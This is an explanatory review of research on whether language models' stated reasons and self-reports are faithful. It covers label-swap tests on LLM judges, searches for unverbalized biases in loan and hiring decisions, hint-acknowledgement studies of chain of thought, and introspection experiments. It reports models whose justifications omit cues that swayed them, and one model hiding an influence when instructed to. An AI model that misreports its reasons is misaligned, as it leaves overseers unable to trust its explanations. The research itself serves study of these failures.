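A model's stated reasons are faithful to the extent that they name the factors that changed its verdict. Testing this requires measuring how far a label shifts the verdicts and how often the reasons mention the label (the acknowledgement rate). Stated reasons here are those a model writes alongside its verdict, not its answers when someone asks directly what swayed it.

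### Labels on answers and stories

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, made both measurements on six LLM judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Each judge had to pick the better text in each pair and give a brief reason.

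The prompt gave the two texts, followed by a one-sentence label for each. The labels might date the first story to 2025 and the second to 1950, for example. Other labels gave the source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and ran the comparison again.

They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap, but their tables report the net change. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), which describes an earlier and smaller version of the experiment, gives the raw figures behind one result. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled new and the other old, and 42% of the time with the labels reversed. The paper reports the difference, 30 percentage points, as the shift. Changes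 in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed.

The table shows the results for stories. Each cell gives the shift towards the first-named label, then the share of justifications that mentioned the label.

| Judge | New over old | Educated over uneducated author | Human over language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points / 0% | 8 / 1.5% | 16 / 0% |
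| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% | 7 / 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% | 45 / 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% | 25 / 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% | 25 / 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% | 11 / 0% |

In the most extreme case, swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, but none of its 200 justifications mentioned a date. Gender and ethnicity labels produced only small shifts with no consistent direction.

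Marioriyad and colleagues ran a much smaller test of "expert", the label closest to prestige. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time with the labels reversed. None of its justifications mentioned either label. Because this 18-point shift is larger than the 7-point shift for "human" over "unknown", they conclude that GPT-4o ranks experts above other humans. But they never paired "expert" with "human" directly, and with one model and 100 questions, the difference between the shifts is only suggestive.

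Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the cues on the factual questions. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications and the author's education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned the date in 57% and education in 76%. The other four judges mentioned education in 7% or fewer and never mentioned the date.

### How much does the silence prove?

Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions across all verdicts, including those the label didn't change. Their rate would therefore be too low for a model that mentioned the label only when it changed the verdict. This doesn't affect rates of zero, because a model that never mentioned the date also didn't mention it in the verdicts the date changed.

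For intermediate rates, the published figures still limit the share of flipped pairs that could contain a mention. Qwen mentioned education in 26 of its 200 justifications for stories (13%), and at least 74 of the 100 pairs flipped. Even if every mention belonged to a different flipped pair, at most 35% of the flipped pairs would contain one.

The way the prompt asked for an explanation is a bigger limitation. It told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A date doesn't make a story better, so a model that took the question literally would discuss the story rather than the date. The required format also made the model give its verdict before explaining it. A model that reasons before choosing has more opportunity to mention the label.

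The judges are also old. Claude 3 Haiku came out in March 2024, and none of the six was released after 2025. The experiment shows that short justifications can leave out a very large effect, but not how often this happens with current models.

### Searching for what models leave out

Marioriyad and colleagues chose their labels in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice, and they let the models reason step by step before deciding. They call what they were looking for an unverbalized bias, which has to meet two conditions:

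- **It changes decisions.** The model sees each case in two versions, one with the cue and one without it (or with its opposite), and McNemar's test must show a significant shift in its decisions.
- **The reasoning rarely cites it.** Among the cases where the decision flipped, the model gives the cue as a justification no more than 30% of the time. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does.

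They searched for such biases in seven models, which decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. The search worked as follows:

1. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and proposed cues that might affect a decision.
2. Another model wrote paired versions of the applications. A third checked that each pair differed only in the cue, and the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed cues because too many pairs failed.
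3. The tested model judged the original applications. If its reasoning already cited a cue in more than 30% of them, the search dropped that cue.
4. The tested model judged the paired versions in growing batches. The search dropped cues that the model cited too often when its decision flipped, and cues that had almost no chance of reaching significance.
5. The cues that survived had to pass a significance threshold adjusted for the number of cues.

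Claude Sonnet 4 showed a religious bias in loan decisions. In one example, two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected the applicant from the majority religion, citing the debt-to-income ratio, but approved the applicant from a minority religion, writing that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the minority version 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision differed between versions.

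The biases reported from the search ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minority applicants. Other biases concerned Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing.

### Most candidate cues did appear in the reasoning

The search also gives evidence that models often mention the cues. For six of the models, Arcuschin and colleagues report the outcome of all 1,926 combinations of cue and model that entered the search.

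| Outcome | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped because the model cited the cue in its ordinary reasoning | 875 | 45% |
| Dropped because the model cited it when decisions flipped | 679 | 35% |
| No significant effect | 323 | 17% |
| Reported as an unverbalized bias | 49 | 3% |

These results don't show that models disclose 97% of what sways them, because the search dropped the 875 combinations in the first row without testing whether the cue changed any decisions. Many of the dropped cues were also ordinary criteria, such as seniority, which a model can cite without admitting to much. Under the 30% threshold, a cue would count as disclosed even if the model didn't mention it in 65% of flipped cases.

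A better guide is how often the models cited each cue when decisions flipped. This rate was available for 1,185 combinations, including those for the seventh model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The models cited the cue more than half the time in 55.5% of these combinations and at most a tenth of the time in 25.3%, so they tended to cite a cue either regularly or hardly ever.

In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, some of the effects that models disclosed were far larger than any they hid. Moving a job applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised one model's interview rate by 20 points, and the model always cited location when its decision flipped. This seems to conflict with the 71-point effect that Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned. The format may explain the difference, since Arcuschin and colleagues asked models to consider all relevant factors step by step before deciding,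 whereas the story judges explained a choice they had already made. The two experiments also used different models and cues.

The search provides no evidence about academic prestige. It generated school prestige as a possible hiring cue, with Ivy League universities in one version of the résumé and community colleges in the other. But the rewritten résumés often changed the degree too, such as from a bachelor's at Harvard to a two-year associate degree. Only 55% of the pairs were clean enough, below the required 75%, so the researchers discarded the cue before testing it. None of the biases they report concerns the prestige of a school or an employer.

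### When the cue is a Stanford professor

A longer-running line of research gives models exam questions with a hint and checks whether their chain of thought mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of the right answers, could sway models without their explanations mentioning it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

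The experimenters planted the cue in both studies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), also led by Arcuschin, found a similar problem without planted cues. When models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the Anthropic test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, some from late 2025 and early 2026. One hint, a prestige cue, attributed an answer to a Stanford professor who was an expert in the subject. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. Young counted a model as swayed if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The professor hint swayed models 2,034 times.

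Young tested whether the models admitted the professor's influence in two ways and got different results. In the first, Young searched the chain of thought for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. In the second, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
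|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two figures for the professor probably measure different things. If a model writes that the professor favours B and that it will check for itself, then argues for B, the phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 could reasonably classify the same argument as not relying on the professor's opinion. If so, the models nearly always mentioned the professor but gave the professor's opinion as a reason only about half the time.

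Across all the hints, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% to 90%, and model size hardly predicted them. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged relying on the professor in only 24% of swayed answers.

These figures are less precise than the number of runs suggests. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75% here and 39% in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some answers may also have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, where only 650 of 5,976 answers switched. If 2% of all answers had switched by chance, that would account for about 120 of the 650.

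Models mention hints more often in their chain of thought than in their final answers. In a simpler keyword count across all the hints, about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers mentioned the hint when it had swayed the model. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An editor who receives only a model's final report could therefore miss a cue that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

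Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, not to explain it, so a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint.

### Which cues do models mention?

Models seem to mention obvious cues more often than subtle ones. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025), models had to say which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The researchers nudged them with written hints or with visual cues, such as a thicker box around one object. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward, mentioned written hints more often than visual cues. Other models hardly ever mentioned either.

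Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models more readily admit relying on a written hint because doing so seems reasonable. They didn't test this explanation, but some other results fit it. In the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, good English raised the interview rate for job applicants by 21.5 points, and 79% of the responses cited it. In Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, where language skill is harder to justify as a criterion, good English added 3.5 points, and the model cited it in 1% of the cases where the decision flipped. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen often mentioned the date of a factual answer, which could be out of date, but seldom or never mentioned the date of a story.

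Young's results fit less well. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged a leaked answer key more often than a professor, even though the answer key is a less respectable source. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Conflict between a hint and the model's own answer may explain these puzzles better than respectability does. If a model has worked out that the answer is C and a hint points to B, the model has to deal with the disagreement in its chain of thought. If the hint also points to C, the model can reach C without mentioning it. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that the reasoning models mentioned a cue more often when it pointed to the wrong answer.

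If this is right, prestige bias in reviewing should be especially hard to see in the reasons a model gives. A paper has no single correct score, so a famous name can raise a 6 to a 7 without contradicting anything in the review. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

It is also unclear whether reasoning models disclose more than other models outside exam questions. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged the influence of cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion 59% of the time, and other models 7%. To test whether this difference carried over to realistic decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues ran their loan search on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and on a standard model built on the same base. They found three unverbalized biases in each. Both models also disclosed about 97% of the cues that affected their decisions. But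 those cues include proper criteria such as income and credit score, so the overall figure could hide a difference in how often the models disclose improper ones.

### Silence isn't necessarily concealment

A model conceals a label's influence only if it represents the label as a reason for its verdict and then leaves that reason out of its explanation. The swap tests show only that the label affected the verdict and that the explanation doesn't mention it. This could happen for at least three reasons other than concealment.

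One possible reason models don't mention a cue is that it can affect the verdict without producing any words about itself. A label in the prompt can simply make the model more likely to write "1" than "2". Suppose a recent date raises the chance that a model picks a certain story from 50% to 70%. In 100 runs, the model picks the story about 70 times. About 20 of those choices are due to the date, but nothing in a single run shows whether it is one of them. The story's merits contributed to all 70 choices, so an explanation that praises the plot is incomplete but not invented.

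A label can also change how a model interprets the rest of the evidence. In one loan case, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Each explanation may report the assessment that led to the decision, but neither mentions that the race label changed that assessment. The halo effect in the finance experiment would work the same way, with a reviewer who finds the figures clearer under a Nobel laureate's name writing that they are clear without mentioning the name.

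The third possibility is that the model follows the conventions of a good review. Reviewers and literary critics justify their verdicts by the qualities of the work, and reviewers rarely write that they recommend a paper because its author is at Harvard. A model that learned from such text would give the same kind of reasons, whatever had determined its choice. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, for example by comparing a model before and after training on reviews that openly discuss the author's standing.

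Models can conceal an influence when told to. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo agree or disagree with political statements while answering as a radical Republican. The role raised its agreement rate by 32 points, and the model mentioned the role in 48% of the relevant responses. When it was also told to hide the role, mentions fell to zero and the effect was 39 points. The paper-recommendation task showed a milder version of this, with an instruction reducing mentions more than it reduced the effect.

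An answer that leaves out the cue under such an instruction looks the same as one that leaves it out without being told to. Evidence of unprompted concealment would have to come from somewhere else, such as a chain of thought that discusses leaving the professor out of the answer. Young found a gap between reasoning and final answers that is compatible with concealment, but the finding doesn't include evidence of that kind.

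### Mentioning a cue doesn't remove its effect

On the factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in about half of their justifications, and the date labels shifted their verdicts towards newer answers by 37 and 32 points. Llama and GPT-4o never mentioned the dates, and their verdicts shifted by 37 and 30 points. The models that mentioned the dates were therefore no less biased, but readers had a chance to notice the bias and discount the verdict.

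Models can also mention a cue that has no measurable effect. Qwen referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its justifications for factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels produced a net shift of only 3 points, which could easily be chance. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5% of ordinary admissions decisions. GPT-4.1 discussed it in 6%, and race had a significant effect of 2.6 points on its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues' search dropped the cue for Grok because Grok mentioned it so often, so they never measured whether it changed Grok's decisions, although they write that the bias operates identically in both models.

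## If asked directly, can a model tell what swayed it?

A user who doubts a model's review can ask, "Did the author's name affect your score?", but there is little reason yet to trust the answer. Few experimenters have checked such answers against a swap test, and none seems to have done so for academic prestige. Models can report some facts about how they make choices, and training makes these reports more accurate, but the evidence comes from tasks very different from reviewing a paper.

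### Where could the answer come from?

A model's answer about what influenced its verdict is a self-report. When a model answers a follow-up question, it can use its activations for the earlier text, including the author line and its own review. If the name's effect left a trace in those activations, the answer might depend on that trace. Here, a self-report counts as introspection only if it draws on the computation that produced the verdict.

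The model could instead infer the answer from the conversation, as any reader could. If its review praises "a distinguished team", it may conclude that the author's standing mattered. Or it could rely on general knowledge. Favouritism towards famous authors is a common topic in writing about peer review, so a model could say the name probably had some effect without considering this particular review. The reply "Yes, I may have given the author the benefit of the doubt" could come from any of these sources.

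The wording of the question can also push the model towards an answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures a similar effect with exam questions. A user's message suggests a wrong answer, and the "caving" rate is the share of originally correct answers that change to the suggested one. "Did the author's name affect your score?" suggests an answer less openly, but it still reveals what the user suspects. "You didn't let the name affect you, did you?" pushes the model towards saying no.

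The question is also ambiguous. A score might be the same as it would have been with no name, but higher than it would have been under an unknown name. Either "yes" or "no" would then be correct, depending on the comparison.

### What is an admission worth?

An admission is evidence of bias only if the model admits influence more often when the name changed its verdict than when it didn't. Suppose a famous name swayed 100 of 400 verdicts. When asked whether the name influenced each verdict, the model answers "yes" for 60% of the swayed verdicts and 50% of the others. A "yes" then raises the probability that the name swayed a verdict only from 25% to about 29%.

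| Model's answer | Swayed | Not swayed | Share swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60 | 150 | 29% |
| "No" | 40 | 150 | 21% |

If the user starts by putting the chance that the name swayed a given verdict at 25%, a "yes" from the model raises it only to about 29%, and a "no" lowers it only to about 21%. The model's answers are nearly useless, even though it may look candid because it admits influence in more than half of all cases. If it instead said "yes" for 80% of the swayed verdicts and 10% of the others, a "yes" would raise the chance to 73% and a "no" would lower it to 7%.

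Accuracy alone can also be misleading. A model that always denied influence would be right on 75% of these verdicts, while the model in the table is right on only 52.5%. But users couldn't learn from the constant denials which verdicts had been influenced.

For some models, a denial that prestige swayed them may usually be correct. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 with no author shown, 7.44 with a prestigious author and 7.38 with a low-prestige one. Pixtral-Large gave 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. None of the differences was statistically significant. Individual scores could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average, but an admission of bias from either model would need strong supporting evidence.

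### How to check a model's answers

The best test combines a swap test with the question:

1. Run a swap test with a famous name and an unknown one, making the model always choose its most likely verdict.
2. Separate the papers whose verdicts flipped from those whose verdicts stayed the same.
3. Return to the conversation that contains the famous name and ask whether the name affected the verdict. Use several wordings, some that suggest "yes" and some that suggest "no".
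4. Ask the same question about something that had no effect in a swap test of its own, such as the manuscript number. This measures how readily the model says "yes" to any such question.
5. Compare how often the model says "yes" for the flipped verdicts and for the others.

If a quarter of the verdicts were swayed, the test would need about 1,000 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between admission rates of 60% and 50%.

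It also treats influence as all or nothing. A name might make a verdict slightly more likely without changing it, and a model that reported that influence would be counted as wrong. To account for this, the experimenter could check whether admissions become more common as the name's effect on the verdict's probability grows.

### What happens when researchers ask why?

In the closest experiment to this one, described in *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small open-weight models 2,116 multiple-choice exam questions, each with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. After answering, the model received a second prompt, "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Eftekharizadeh also ran each question without the sentence about the expert, to measure how much it changed the answers.

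The table shows how much more often each model chose the expert's wrong answer with the sentence than without it. It also shows how often the model's explanation mentioned the expert, both when the model had followed the expert's opinion and when it had not.

| Model | Increase in choosing the wrong answer | Mentions when followed | Mentions when resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.84% | 1.12% |
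| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 3.12% | 16.70% |

In Qwen3-8B, a mention of the expert was evidence that the model had not followed the expert, and lowered the odds that it had by a factor of about five. The model seems to have mentioned the expert mainly to disagree, so it would be wrong to treat every mention as an admission of influence.

As with the story judges, the prompt may have discouraged admissions by inviting reasons why X is right. Eftekharizadeh also cut the explanations off after 48 tokens (a few dozen words) and turned off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning. Some answers would have matched the expert's anyway, since the models chose those options about 22% of the time without the expert. Nobody asked the models whether the expert had influenced them.

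Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the expert's opinion internally when explaining their answers. The models' activations clearly encoded which answer the expert had named, but this alone doesn't show that the explanations used that information. In one model, changing the activations along the direction that encoded the expert's answer also changed how the explanation was likely to begin. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which contained no real information about the expert, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect seems to have come from disturbing the activations at all. Eftekharizadeh concludes that it remains open whether the explanations draw on the cause of the answer.

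Models can also fail to report a cause that appears in their own reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into each model's chain of thought telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

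| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually gave some other explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. In one of the answers that disclosed the reason, the model described the inserted text as part of its private reasoning. This suggests that the model could still see the text, at least in that case. If so, it could have answered correctly by rereading its reasoning, without needing introspection.

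The disclosure rates may be too low, because the models didn't always follow the inserted sentence. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question after all 30,000 runs that contained one. When the reason was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 43.6% of its lists. If the total includes those lists, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed the reason in up to 63% of the cases where it left the item out. The correction is much smaller for the two Qwen models, which nearly always followed the sentence.

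All three models disclosed plausible reasons more often than extreme ones. This fits Balasubramanian and colleagues' suggestion that models disclose an influence more readily when it seems reasonable. It is hard to know whether an author's reputation would count as reasonable, because some reviewers would defend considering it and others would be embarrassed to admit it.

### Models that deny a bias and still show it

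Models often appear unbiased when asked directly about social groups, but not in indirect tests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to direct questions about groups with the decisions it made while playing people from those groups. The direct questions revealed a significant bias in 1 of 12 cases, and the simulated decisions did in 11 of 12. The average difference between groups was 0.083 for the questions and 0.549 for the decisions.

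However, a model that makes a liberal and a conservative character act differently may be trying to portray them realistically rather than judging either unfairly. The contrast shows that direct questions can miss strong associations, but it doesn't show how the model would treat real people from those groups.

Bai and colleagues tested models indirectly by having them pair groups with words, without explaining their choices. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that models such as GPT-4 largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements but still made stereotyped pairings. Larger models tended to show more of this implicit bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) suggests that the two results may differ because developers train models to suppress openly discriminatory statements without removing the associations the models learned from human text.

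If that explanation is right, models might admit prestige bias more readily, since developers may have tried less hard to train it away. But if a model admits the bias because of what it knows about peer review in general, the admission would reveal no more about a particular verdict than a trained denial would.

Broad self-descriptions may also be poor guides to behaviour. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated how altruistic they were and then made a series of choices between two options. Their average self-rating was 77.5% of the way up the scale, and they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Models that rated themselves higher tended to behave more altruistically, but the correlation of 0.36 wasn't statistically significant. With 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.67.

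### How well can people answer the same question?

People also often fail to identify what swayed them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

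Another of their experiments is closer to prestige bias. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent more favourably, although he was the same man with the same accent. They denied that liking him had affected these ratings. Students who saw the cold version tended to think instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

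Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually explain their behaviour using everyday theories about what causes such behaviour. Their main evidence was that outside observers, who knew only what had happened, gave much the same explanations as the participants. If outsiders can give the same explanations, the participants' explanations don't demonstrate special access to the causes of their behaviour.

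Critics objected that the researchers had sometimes asked about the wrong cause. The shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and, when they couldn't see a difference, favoured the pair they had looked at most recently. Position would then have affected their choices only through the order in which they looked. A shopper who denied choosing a pair *because it was on the right* could have been describing the decision accurately.

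Another objection is that these experiments measured average effects, but the researchers asked individuals about their own choices. Some shoppers would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay, so they were right to deny that its position mattered. Researchers can check a language model's answers about individual verdicts much more directly, because a swap test can rerun the model's choice, which is impossible with a shopper.

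The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report best on thoughts they are having at the time, and less well when asked later why they did something. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, cite a study in which the weights people said they gave to different features correlated at about 0.8 with the weights behind their choices, but other studies found much less accuracy.

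In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for the choice, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they were clearly building those reasons from the photograph in front of them. But the faces were often similar and little depended on the choice, so the result may not apply to decisions that people care about. It also doesn't show that people's reasons are wrong when nobody has switched the photographs.

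Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) named the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Most people can't be less biased than the typical person, so many who think they are must be wrong. Any one of them may still be right, because the comparison doesn't measure each person's bias.

Human self-reports are therefore a modest standard, and a model could do worse or better. The observer comparison and the objection about individual cases apply equally to models.

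### Can models report the weights behind their choices?

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could report how much weight they gave different features when making a choice. They invented 100 scenarios, such as Macbeth buying a condo, each with five features, such as size and ceiling height, and drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. They then trained the models on 50 choices per scenario that followed those weights, without showing them the weights.

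To find the weights the models had actually learned, the researchers had them make new choices and fitted a regression to them. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each feature. The models couldn't work out the weights from their choices, or from common sense, because the weights were random.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
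|---|---|---|
| Weights learned in the experiment | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' own weights in new scenarios | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which hadn't learned the random weights, gave reports that were almost uncorrelated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). This is good evidence that the trained models' reports depended on something they had learned about their own choices.

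The figures for the models' own weights are weaker evidence, though they are closer to what a user would want to know. A model that prefers larger condos may say so because it knows that most people do. A correlation of 0.46 also explains only about 21% of the variation. Training raised the correlation to about 0.5. The training examples used random weights, so they couldn't have taught the models which features people usually prefer. But some of the improvement could have come from learning how to use the scale, such as when to give a negative weight.

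Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose in a certain way might also teach it to describe itself in a matching way, even if it doesn't examine its choices as it makes them.

A high correlation can also hide a complete denial of prestige bias. In an invented example, a reviewer gives the following weights:

| Factor | Actual weight | Reported weight |
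|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 90 | 90 |
| Evidence | 80 | 80 |
| Clarity | 60 | 60 |
| Originality | 50 | 50 |
| Author's reputation | 40 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.92 because the reviewer reports the four respectable factors perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues used features such as ceiling height, which a model has no reason to deny considering. Researchers studying prestige would need to measure the accuracy of its reported weight separately.

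### Can models notice a change to their own activations?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) changed models' internal states directly. He built a steering vector for a concept such as writing in capital letters, similar to the vector for expert prose in the exam experiment. He then added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

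Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength. They sometimes reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases they couldn't have inferred it from their own output.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. But if he had also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text.

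Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable and notes that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation. He also warns that a model may correctly detect an injection but invent details about what it felt like.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the injection test just by noticing that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often tell injected trials from normal ones, but they also reported injections in many of the trials where only the prompt was strange. Even when given separate options for an altered prompt and altered activations, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models Lindsey studied, because only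 Anthropic can inject concepts into them.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, agree that models mainly detect that something is unusual, though they count this as a form of introspection. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of the injections and correctly named at most 14%. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

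Injections also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to absurd questions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt it had hands, and 16% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen answered "yes" more often at such settings when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so they conclude that some detection is genuine. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had.

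Another version of the test avoids yes-or-no answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of OLMo 3 32B for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer (chance is 11.1%). But a simple classifier reading the activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it scored well above chance even on a network with random, untrained weights. The change leaves such an obvious trace that a model may need little knowledge of its own reasoning to find it. When the researchers made the change a few layers later, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

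*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an anomaly could be the first step in introspection rather than a rival explanation. Even so, this ability would be of little use for detecting prestige bias. A famous author's name is a normal part of a manuscript, and its effect on a score is part of how the model normally processes text, so there may be no anomaly to notice. If the model did notice one, it would still have to identify the name as the cause, and the models in these experiments did worst at identifying causes.

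### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A model has privileged access to its own workings if it can report something about them that an outsider with the same visible information can't. To test for this, researchers usually train model A to predict its own behaviour and model B to predict A's behaviour from the same examples. If A's predictions are more accurate, A may be using information that isn't visible from outside.

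In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues found that models could be trained to predict their own behaviour better than other models could predict it, but only on simple tasks. A model could also succeed by working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing why it would give that answer.

Other tests have given different results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave to the sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive about how well the newest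 commercial models know their own behaviour, but it found that even large models had very limited knowledge of their internal mechanisms.

Some of models' apparent successes at saying what swayed them can be matched without examining how they reached their answers. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict whether they leaned more on a fact they had learned or on a contradictory one in the prompt. This is close to asking what swayed an answer. They trained simple classifiers only on the model's initial representations of two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time, and the models 42% to 54%. The models may therefore have relied on clues such as how well known a place is.

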